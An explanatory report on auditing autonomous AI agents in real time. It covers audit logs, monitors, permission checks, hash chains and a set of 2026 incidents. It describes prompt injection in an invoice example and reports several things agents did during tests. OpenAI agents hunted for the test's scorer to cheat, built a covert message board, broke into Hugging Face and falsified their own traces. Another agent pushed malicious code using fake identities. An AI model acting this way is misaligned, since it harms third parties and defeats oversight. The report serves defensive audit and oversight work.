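# Real-time auditing of autonomous AI agents: what it requires, who could do it, and when rules are due

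## What does it mean to audit an AI agent in real time?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little human direction. An agent asked to book a holiday can search for flights, fill in the forms and pay, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Real-time auditing means checking an agent's actions against stated rules while it runs, and keeping records that an outside party can verify. It involves both the company that builds the model or the agent (the developer) and the company that puts it to use (the deployer), which may be the same firm.

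*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) gave the idea roughly its present form. It proposed three measures for systems that can act several times before a person notices: identifiers that mark an action as an agent's, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. The paper presented these as options for further study rather than immediate adoption, partly because a record of an agent's actions can also reveal what its user does.

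### The agent loop

An agent runs as a loop between a language model and the ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to act outside the model, such as by running a command, querying a database or sending a message. The harness executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. Everything between the user's request and that message counts as one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

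The model only produces text, and other software carries out the actions it requests, so a program can always check a request before it is carried out. Who controls that check varies. For example, Codex restricts the commands that run through its own shell tool, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

The prompt is a poor record of the run. It grows with every result, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex replaces an overlong prompt with a shorter list of items representing the conversation so far. Anyone who wants to know afterwards what the agent did needs a separately stored trace (the ordered record of inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results).

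Tool results also enter the same prompt as the user's instructions. Suppose an employee tells a company's bill-paying agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 4,800 euros. The agent opens the invoice, and its text enters the prompt, including a notice that the supplier has changed banks, with details of a new account. These details don't match the company's supplier database. The agent could next call a tool to pay the old account, pay the new one, edit the database or ask the employee a question.

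Suppliers do change banks, so the line may be true. It may also be a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in material an agent will read to steer the agent's behavior. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, describe a real case from 2025 in which hidden text on a web page directed Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract the login details.

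### Logging, monitoring, blocking and auditing

Logging is the keeping of records. It stops nothing, and the records may sit unread for years.

A monitor is a program, often an AI model, that reads an agent's trace and flags or stops suspect actions. Chan and colleagues distinguish monitoring from logging by comparing it to moderation in a messaging app, where a filter can delete a harmful message at once whether or not the company keeps chat logs. They noted in 2024 that some cloud providers already offered certain customers language models without logging, on condition of live monitoring for abuse. Bolin likewise explains that OpenAI built Codex to work for customers who have opted out of data retention. A provider can therefore monitor an agent at every step and keep no record, which leaves an auditor with nothing to read unless the customer keeps its own log.

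Blocking stops an action, usually with a permission check that runs before a tool call and tests whether the agent is allowed to make it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six responses besides allowing or refusing the call: pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's authority, modify the call, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back an effect that has already occurred. Most of these would suit the invoice. For example, the harness could hold the payment until an employee has phoned the supplier, or change the call so that the money goes to the account on file.

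Auditing checks conduct against a standard, for someone the operator must answer to, such as a board, a regulator or a court. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define it as reconstructing behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility, all from trustworthy evidence. They argue that blocking prevents harm in the moment but does not by itself let anyone establish compliance afterwards. Two runtime enforcement tools they reviewed keep an agent's history in memory and save no durable record. They also allow for a third verdict besides "comply" and "violate", for cases where the evidence is not enough to decide. For example, a company may require a person to approve any payment to a new account. If the log has no place to record approvals, the auditor cannot decide whether such a payment broke the rule, however many other events the log contains.

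Auditing is therefore the most demanding of the four activities, and a large log does not amount to an audit. Tallam similarly treats audit as "evidence production designed for the auditor, the regulator, and the incident responder".

| Activity | In the invoice example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The system stores the invoice text, the payment request and the bank's reply | Nobody may look until the real supplier complains |
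| Monitoring | A program flags that the account differs from the one on file | The money may already have gone |
| Blocking | The payment waits until an employee confirms the account | Without a record, an outsider cannot tell whether the check ran |
| Auditing | An assessor establishes whether the payment followed the rule on new accounts, and who approved it | The verdict does not bring the money back |

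Real-time auditing needs monitoring, blocking, record-keeping and an outside party. The nearest established term, real-time failure detection, is narrower. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by researchers from companies, universities and civil society groups, defines it as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or escalates to a person. That definition covers monitoring and blocking, but it doesn't include an outside party, and a company could meet it without keeping any records as evidence.

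### Three speeds of checking

A check can run before a tool call executes, seconds or minutes after it, or in a periodic review weeks or months later.

A program can check an agent's tool calls before they run without adding much delay. Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, software that intercepts each call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to produce its output. It also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The evidence on delay is stronger than the evidence on blocking, because 48 selected attacks show little about how Aegis would perform against an attacker who studies the filter and adapts.

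Human approval is much slower, and people tire of giving it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how customers use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approve every action in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. In traffic from other companies' agents, some form of human involvement was likewise less common on complex tasks (67% of tool calls) than on the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic does not interpret this as neglect, because experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. On that reading, people move from checking actions beforehand to stepping in midway, which matters a good deal when an action cannot be undone.

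Another weakness of checks made beforehand is that they must produce a decision immediately, usually on one call at a time. Chan and colleagues conclude that real-time checks best suit clear rules, such as limits on tools, caps on usage or a ban on leaking sensitive data. Tallam adds that a sequence of individually permitted actions can have a result nobody authorised. For the invoice agent, editing a supplier's bank details and paying a known supplier at the account on file are both routine clerical tasks. If the agent does them in that order, 4,800 euros may go to a stranger even though each call passed its check.

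A monitor that reads the whole trace a minute later could notice the pair, but too late to prevent the payment. It can still prevent the next payment to the same account, halt whatever else the agent is doing, and prompt the company to ask its bank for a recall, which may fail. Chan and colleagues compare this kind of intervention to a bank suspending an account on suspicion of fraud. The deployer pauses the agent until it has confirmed that the user approved the activity.

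How much harm such a check can prevent depends on how long the agent runs. According to Anthropic, the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so a check that takes a minute finishes after a typical turn has ended. Longer turns allow more time to intervene, but also more time for something to go wrong. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

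Periodic review comes too late to prevent the actions it covers, but it can find patterns that no single run reveals. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff over a long period, where bias might show only across many decisions. In the invented company, a quarterly review might find that a dozen suppliers had "changed banks" based on a line in an invoice, and the company could then rewrite its rule on new accounts. Such a review depends entirely on what the system saved at the time. Nian and colleagues point out that an investigator cannot later add fields that nobody captured or make an unprotected log trustworthy.

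### Actions that nobody can undo

Only a check beforehand can prevent the harm from an irreversible action. Checks made minutes later limit how often the harm recurs, and periodic reviews determine who was responsible and what should change. Partnership on AI counts financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data and sent communications as irreversible. It would base the strength of the controls on whether the action is reversible, the stakes, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as keep a memory across sessions or choose its own tools.

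Irreversible actions appear to be a small share of agents' tool calls. In a sample of 998,481 calls by customers' agents, Anthropic judged 0.8%, or about 8,000, to be irreversible. Across the whole sample, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. These figures are rough and come from one provider. Claude classified each call in isolation, and Anthropic could not tell whether the actions were real or part of a test. The share of "action" tools, which edit files, run code or move money, is also growing. Srikumar and Nguyen put it at 27% in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026.

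If the true share is close to 1%, a company can use slow, expensive checks, including a human signature, on the calls that need them and cheap automatic checks on the rest. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend this kind of tiering, with the heaviest monitoring on the highest-stakes deployments. Sorting the calls is hard, though. An edit to the supplier database is reversible until a payment relies on it, so a system that sorts calls one by one will put some dangerous ones in the cheap tier.

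Some engineers would rather confine agents to a closed environment and limit what they can do from the start than monitor them as they act. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that such limits matter but argue that they work only against failures somebody has predicted. That seems right for the invoice agent, which cannot do its job without the power to pay. Srikumar and Nguyen also concede that mature monitoring that can handle the current volume of agents does not yet exist, and they complain that companies decide what to monitor based more on engineering budgets than on risk.

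Real-time auditing of agents thus depends on three things. The first is a set of logs, permission checks and monitors that keep pace with the agent's loop and produce trustworthy evidence. The second is an institution outside the company with enough access to examine that evidence. The third is a legal duty, because without one a company can decide that the checks cost too much.

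## How late were the agent incidents of 2026 noticed?

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests AI models) each found that agents in their cybersecurity tests had acted against other people's computer systems. The tests ran with some of the usual safeguards switched off so that the testers could see what the models could do. The evidence is weaker for two other incidents, one involving Australia's Medicare portal and one in an OpenAI training run in September.

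A faster monitor shortens the time before anyone notices what an agent has done, but it doesn't stop an operator from seeing the alert and carrying on, or from taking weeks to tell the victim.

| Incident | Agent acted | Operator noticed | Outsiders learned | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | 20 July, 9 days after the start | Hugging Face found the intrusion itself by 13 July and learned its source on 20 July | OpenAI staff saw earlier alerts and let the tests go on |
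| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | Between 21 and 30 July, about 3 months after the first case | Public statement on 30 July | The evidence sat in unreviewed transcripts |
| AISI's cyber test | 25–28 July | 28 July, up to 3 days after the first action | GitHub before the public report of 4 August | No monitor watched the test itself |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | Unclear |
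| Medicare portal (provisional dates) | 18 June | Unclear | Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later | Unclear |

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In early July OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require breaking into a piece of software through one specified flaw. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the tasks remain unsolved by any model. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face, and downloaded four private code repositories.

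Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security software uses language models to separate real signals from routine noise, and a combination of such signals exposed the intrusion. The company cut the agents off on 13 July and told the public on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were.

Hugging Face reconstructed what had happened by having AI agents read more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because the logs were full of attack code, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Its later timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, recovered from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox. These records showed what the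 intruder did but not who was running it. Identifiers of the kind Chan and colleagues proposed would show who was running an agent, although one using stolen credentials may not carry an identifier.

Faster checking would have helped Hugging Face, because a response in the first few hours could have confined the damage to a handful of machines. The agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that staff could previously take longer to see one.

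OpenAI was slower. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. At first this seemed unrelated to the intrusion. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys and login credentials.

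On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. Hugging Face had published the intrusion four days before OpenAI made the connection, so this incident is unlikely to have been a stunt to show off a powerful new model. Some commentators had wondered whether the summer's incidents were such stunts, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

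OpenAI had seen related behaviour much earlier, so the delay was longer than the nine days between the first commands on Hugging Face's machines and that conversation. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal server on 12 May. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

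The shared server then crashed on 4 July. Staff investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, reported the software flaw to the manufacturer and resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

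OpenAI's main problem was therefore the decision it made after the alert of 27 June, not slow monitoring. The alert came a day after agents first gained administrator access and two weeks before the breach. OpenAI concedes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or what the messages between agents meant. They dealt with a compromised server but did not address the agents' behaviour. Stopping the test on 27 June might still not have prevented the breach, since the shutdown of 5 July kept the agents offline for only three days.

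OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now applies to agents' reasoning text would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. However, it made that estimate knowing what to look for, and an alert in June had achieved nothing. A new rule on responding to alerts may matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

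OpenAI already had one of the missing checks, a model called auto-review that examines risky tool calls in Codex. The company ran several of the July traces through auto-review and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI had not applied this check to the research tests, where an unreleased model did most of the damage.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI brought in outside investigators 16 days after the breach ended. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

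The researchers received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 traces that included the agents' raw reasoning. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were searching for solutions to their tasks, but METR found that they mainly wanted information about the program that scored the test, because many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible.

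Many traces ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, far more than three people could read in six days. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading and spot-checked the results where they could. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two datasets.

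The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one trace, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR judges that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have caught such a lie.

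Still, the researchers could not have covered this much material in the time without AI help. Their figures for the scale of the activity are firmer than their accounts of why particular agents acted, which depend more heavily on summaries that nobody could fully check. For the scale, they traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the traces they had came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

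The records were also flawed. The traces gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. Most traces were missing small stretches of activity. At least 96 contained falsified tool calls, in which the trace showed a different command from the one that ran. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious experiments, but more careful ones would have been harder to spot. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. But METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI provided, so OpenAI's statement can be true only if the monitors read a different record.

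The investigation cannot establish how late OpenAI noticed. OpenAI set the scope at 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the traces dated from 7 July or later, and Fortune (2026) gives this shorter period as the scope. The scope did not include the effectiveness of the safeguards or of OpenAI's own investigation, so the evidence on the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. Its account is more credible because it had little to gain from admitting them, but METR could not check for other missed warnings.

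METR also acknowledges that, while drafting and editing, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions. A full inquiry into causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's report on METR's proposals. That would require something closer to an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer for longer than a few visits.

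### Three months in Anthropic's transcripts

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). During tests in a third party's environment, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six were involved, four of which affected the same organisation (figures quoted in Willison, 2026). The earliest incident dated from April.

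The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the player proves an attack succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the practice environment connected to the internet.

Anthropic's stored transcripts were good enough that a review of nine days or less found incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Occasional human sampling would probably have missed them, because only about one run in 23,500 was involved. A person who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing one. An automatic search of every transcript was the realistic way to find them, and Anthropic could have run it in April.

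A check during the tests would have been better still. A ban on contacting machines outside the practice network is the sort of clear rule that Chan and colleagues consider suitable for real-time enforcement. Such a check could have stopped the first intrusion, and an alert in April would have given Anthropic a chance to disconnect the environment before later runs. But people who believe an environment is offline may see no reason to watch for internet traffic.

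### AISI's July test

AISI's incident was noticed much sooner, and it provides a measured rate of misconduct, though under unusual conditions. The institute ran seven models through 122 attempts at a security challenge on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, or 8%. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press for its approval, which a human maintainer refused.

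Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). There were none in the 44 runs of other models.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters and not told the agents what to avoid online. Errors in some of the instructions also made the task look impossible within its limits. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The contrast with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 shows how strongly the rate depends on the conditions.

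Anthropic later simulated a Mythos 5 incident with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that the company called concerning. They took these actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so the test doesn't show how they would behave on a system they believed was real.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and they ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. OpenAI's staff had also investigated their alert of 27 June, but AISI's staff stopped the test. AISI's staff informed GitHub before AISI disclosed the incident publicly on 4 August, the date given in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*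 (2026).

But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that a real-time monitor could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now introducing one. Of the five incidents, this is the clearest case for real-time monitoring, because staff responded promptly once they had an alert and could reconstruct the runs from their records.

### The September training run and the Medicare portal

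On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the internet without permission and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had disclosed the incident and announced a wider pause for its most capable models. The disclosure came at most five days after the incident, compared with ten for the Hugging Face breach. This may reflect quicker escalation after July, but the dates don't show how soon anyone noticed or whether an earlier alert would have stopped the query.

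The longest delay involved the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent acted there on 18 June, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Both dates are provisional, and they don't establish when the agent's operator found out. If the operator found out in September, the fault lay in monitoring or in unread records, as it did at Anthropic. If the operator knew in June or July, faster checking would not have helped the government, which needed prompt notice to examine its own systems and find out whether the agent had reached anyone's data.

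## What must be logged for an agent's actions to be auditable?

An auditor can check only what the system saved. The traces that METR read lacked timestamps for individual actions, and Hugging Face's logs did not show whose agents had broken in. A company that runs agents therefore has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

### The fields of an audit record

An audit record is a structured log entry that serves as evidence of what an agent did and under whose authority. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that writes one such entry for every action. Each entry includes the action the model proposed, the rules that software checked it against, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the material the agent had read, the software versions involved, and who delegated the task.

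The table shows what such a record could contain for the invoice agent. In this example, the agent asked to pay the new account, and an employee approved the payment after phoning the supplier.

| Field | Entry for the payment | What it lets an auditor establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time and position | 14 October 2026, 10:42:07 UTC, record 118 | Whether the approval came before the payment |
| Agent and versions | Invoice agent 2.3, with the versions of its model and payment tool | Whether a software update changed the agent's behaviour |
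| Delegated by | M. Keller, accounts department: "pay invoice 2071" | On whose instruction the agent acted |
| Permission used | Pay suppliers up to 5,000 euros | Whether the agent had the authority |
| Tool | Bank transfer | Which outside system should hold a matching record |
| Parameters | 4,800 euros to the account ending 7731 | Where the money went |
| Material read | Invoice 2071; supplier database entry with the account ending 0264 | Where the new account number came from |
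| Rule checked | "New accounts need approval", version 4: hold for a person | Whether the check ran |
| Approval | J. Ortiz, 10:41:30, signed; the screen showed both accounts | Who accepted the change, and what that person knew |
| Result | Bank accepted the transfer, reference 55190 | Whether the payment happened |

The approval field must record more than the fact that someone approved. Bindschaedler and colleagues would also store the text the approver saw and a cryptographic signature tying the approver to that specific action. If the screen had shown only the supplier's name and the amount, Ortiz would have knowingly approved only an ordinary invoice, not a change of bank account.

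Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the one moment when a safety rule had evaluated a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one relevant, while a query on the rule field returned only the relevant entry. They designed both the incident and the queries, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

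Their record leaves out the model's reasoning text. Reasoning varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some model providers may forbid customers to log it. The omission matters little for checking whether a payment followed a rule. It would have seriously hindered METR, which used the agents' raw reasoning to work out why they attacked Hugging Face.

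Widely used software may not keep records like these. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with 35 tools and about 18,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. ZeroClaw had no structured audit trail of the agent's actions. It had a shared component for reporting events, but 68 of its 200 source files bypassed it and wrote their own log messages.

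### Five conditions for a sound verdict

Nian and colleagues argue that an auditor's verdict on an agent must state what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied, who was responsible, and how far anyone can trust the evidence. For the verdict to be defensible, each part requires one condition, which they call a dimension of auditability.

| Dimension | How to measure it | How the invoice log could fall short |
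|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions recorded, and share of the needed fields kept for each | The log notes a bank transfer but not the account |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases recorded, including retries and approvals | The log omits a first attempt that a rule blocked |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record | The log has no field for approvals |
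| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility | The log names the agent but not Keller |
| Evidence integrity | A scale: 0 for no protection, 1 for append-only, 2 for hash-chained, 3 for signed | An administrator can alter the account number unnoticed |

Lifecycle coverage, which includes logging blocked attempts, is easy to overlook. Suppose a rule blocks the payment to the new account, so the agent edits the supplier database and then pays "the account on file". A log of only successful actions would show a routine edit followed by a routine payment, and an auditor would need the record of the blocked attempt to see that the agent got around the rule.

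Nian and colleagues support their argument with three measurements. For the first, a program scanned the source code of six well-known open-source agent projects without running them. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. These are security flaws, not missing log fields, so they are indirect evidence about auditability. The reasoning is that a project that does not validate tool inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records of tool calls.

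The second measurement was the test of Aegis, the filter that added only milliseconds to each call. Aegis also wrote a signed, hash-chained record of each call, including the full parameters, the output and the decision. The record included the agent's identity but only part of the chain of delegation behind the call.

The third concerned what an auditor can recover when the logs are missing. Each agent in a group of four to six chose its words with a slight statistical bias that a holder of the secret key could detect. The method attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent from the final text alone. After the researchers removed every agent identifier, it attributed 22% to 24% correctly, compared with at most 4% for the other methods they tested. An accuracy of 22% to 24% is too low to assign blame, and the method cannot be used to determine whether an agent broke a rule.

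Together, the measurements are reasonable evidence that good records are practical to keep and that reconstruction is a poor substitute for them. They do not show that anyone can carry out a complete audit. Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves, did not assess any single deployed system on all five dimensions, and give no guidance on how high a system should score on each.

### An agent's claim and the evidence for it

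Agents report on their own work, and a log can easily store these reports as if they were facts. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often an agent hands back work without any record in its log that anyone checked it. They analysed 45 sessions that the first author had with the Copilot coding agent in the editor VS Code between April and October 2026, and divided them into episodes, each lasting from one human prompt to the next.

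The agent edited code in 893 episodes. A set of rules classified 224 of these (25.1%) as unverified, meaning the agent ran no check after its last edit. Tests, builds and running the changed program all counted as checks. The first author inspected 30 episodes with each label and found that 25 of the "unverified" labels and 29 of the "verified" ones were correct. After adjusting for both kinds of error, the estimated share of unverified episodes is 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%.

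So about one in four code-changing episodes ended unverified in one developer's work with one product. The true figure could be lower, because the logs do not show tests that the developer ran by hand, or higher, because the prototype counts failed checks as verification. The figure also depends on what the rules count as verification. The first version of the rules gave 42.1%, mainly because it missed some of the informal ways the agent tested its work.

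In the same logs, 40 of 3,548 requests to edit a file (1.1%) never succeeded, so a log that recorded only requests would list edits that were never made. An audit record needs to store claims, such as the invoice agent's message "invoice paid", separately from evidence, such as the bank's reference number.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

The company that keeps a log may have reasons to alter it, and so may an intruder. A hash chain makes alterations detectable. A hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. In a hash chain, the system computes each entry's hash from the record itself and the hash of the entry before:

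h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the record at position i, h(i) is the hash stored with it, and H is the hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of an earlier hash. A shortened log for the invoice would have four entries:

1. The agent opens the invoice. The system stores r(1) and h(1).
2. The agent asks to pay the account ending 7731. The system computes h(2) from h(1) and r(2).
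3. Ortiz approves the payment. The system computes h(3) from h(2) and r(3).
4. The bank accepts the transfer. The system computes h(4) from h(3) and r(4).

Suppose someone later changes the account number in r(2). An auditor who recomputes the second hash gets a string that differs from the stored h(2). If they also replace h(2), the stored h(3) no longer matches, and replacing h(3) makes h(4) wrong, and so on through every later hash.

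A culprit who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash in the chain. This takes very little time. Khan and Kumar K S's prototype checked a chain of 42,398 events in about a third of a second on a laptop, and rebuilding a chain takes roughly the same computation. The forged chain is internally consistent, so an auditor can detect the forgery only by comparing it with a hash from the original chain that was kept out of the culprit's reach.

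Deleting the end of the log is even simpler. If someone removes the approval and the payment, the first two entries are still consistent with each other. Only a person who holds h(3) or h(4) can tell that entries are missing.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these limits on a simulated log of 10,000 events. They edited, deleted and swapped entries at ten positions, and created forks, which are alternative versions of the log that share its beginning and then diverge. The chain alone revealed every swap, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because there was no later entry to check it against. It also missed all ten forks, and detecting those required comparing them with hashes that the system had already published outside the log. These results follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the software implements it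 correctly.

### Who holds the latest hash

An outside holder needs to keep only one hash per batch of events, not the whole log. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built groups events into batches of, say, 100. It hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the batch. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The company publishes that hash. To prove later that a particular payment record belonged to the batch, it supplies the record and about seven intermediate hashes, and the other 99 records stay private.

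The holder could be a customer, an auditor, a timestamping service or a public log that several organisations watch. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that even an append-only log requires everyone to trust the operator if it is run within the same organisation. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain, which helps when two companies in a dispute never agreed on an intermediary. They concede that a timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and simpler for companies that have agreed on an intermediary.

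Neither speed nor cost is much of an obstacle. Recording took about 48 millionths of a second per event. The researchers estimate that publishing hashes for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost $2.30 on a low-fee network built on the Ethereum blockchain, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, this batch size leaves an intruder 100 seconds to rewrite the newest entries before their hash is published. Batches of ten shorten this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the low-fee network to about $23.

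### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

If an agent can falsify a log entry before the system hashes it, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their traces, the hash chain will still pass every later check.

The agent should have no access to the recorder that logs its actions. The recorder belongs in the software that receives and carries out each tool call, and it should copy the command and result directly from that software, not from the agent's description of them. It should run under an account the agent cannot use and promptly send each entry to another machine. OpenAI's agents could have edited any log kept on the internal server they took over. In *AGTP-LOG*, a proposed standard for logging events in an agent's life, Hood (2026) states the general principle that the audited party must not be able to forge its own trail.

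Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that, even with separation, nobody can trust new entries once an intruder fully controls the machine that runs the recorder, although copies already sent elsewhere can still be trusted. Signatures don't solve this either. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes a system that signs the record of a whole agent run, and warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check would detect.

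The hardest problem is an action that never reaches the recorder. If the invoice agent contacts the bank directly, the log shows no gap, because the entries before and after the missing payment still link to each other. Even well-instrumented systems miss some evidence. In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric captured every expected call to a model and to tools that use a common connection standard, but only about 65% of the kinds of evidence each scenario was supposed to produce.

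Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recording software on hardware that can prove to an outsider which version of that software it is running. This would show that nobody had disabled the recorder, though not that every action went through it. A more ordinary remedy is to compare the agent's log with records kept by others. The company's bank statement will list a transfer even if the agent's log doesn't, which is one reason to record the bank's reference number.

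### Tracing responsibility from agent to agent

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, including those of other companies. Suppose the invoice agent asks a payment company's agent to make the transfer. The bank then sees a request from the payment company's agent and nothing about Keller, who started the task. Tallam explains that existing authorisation systems usually check a request against a single identity, typically the latest caller, and discard the earlier callers.

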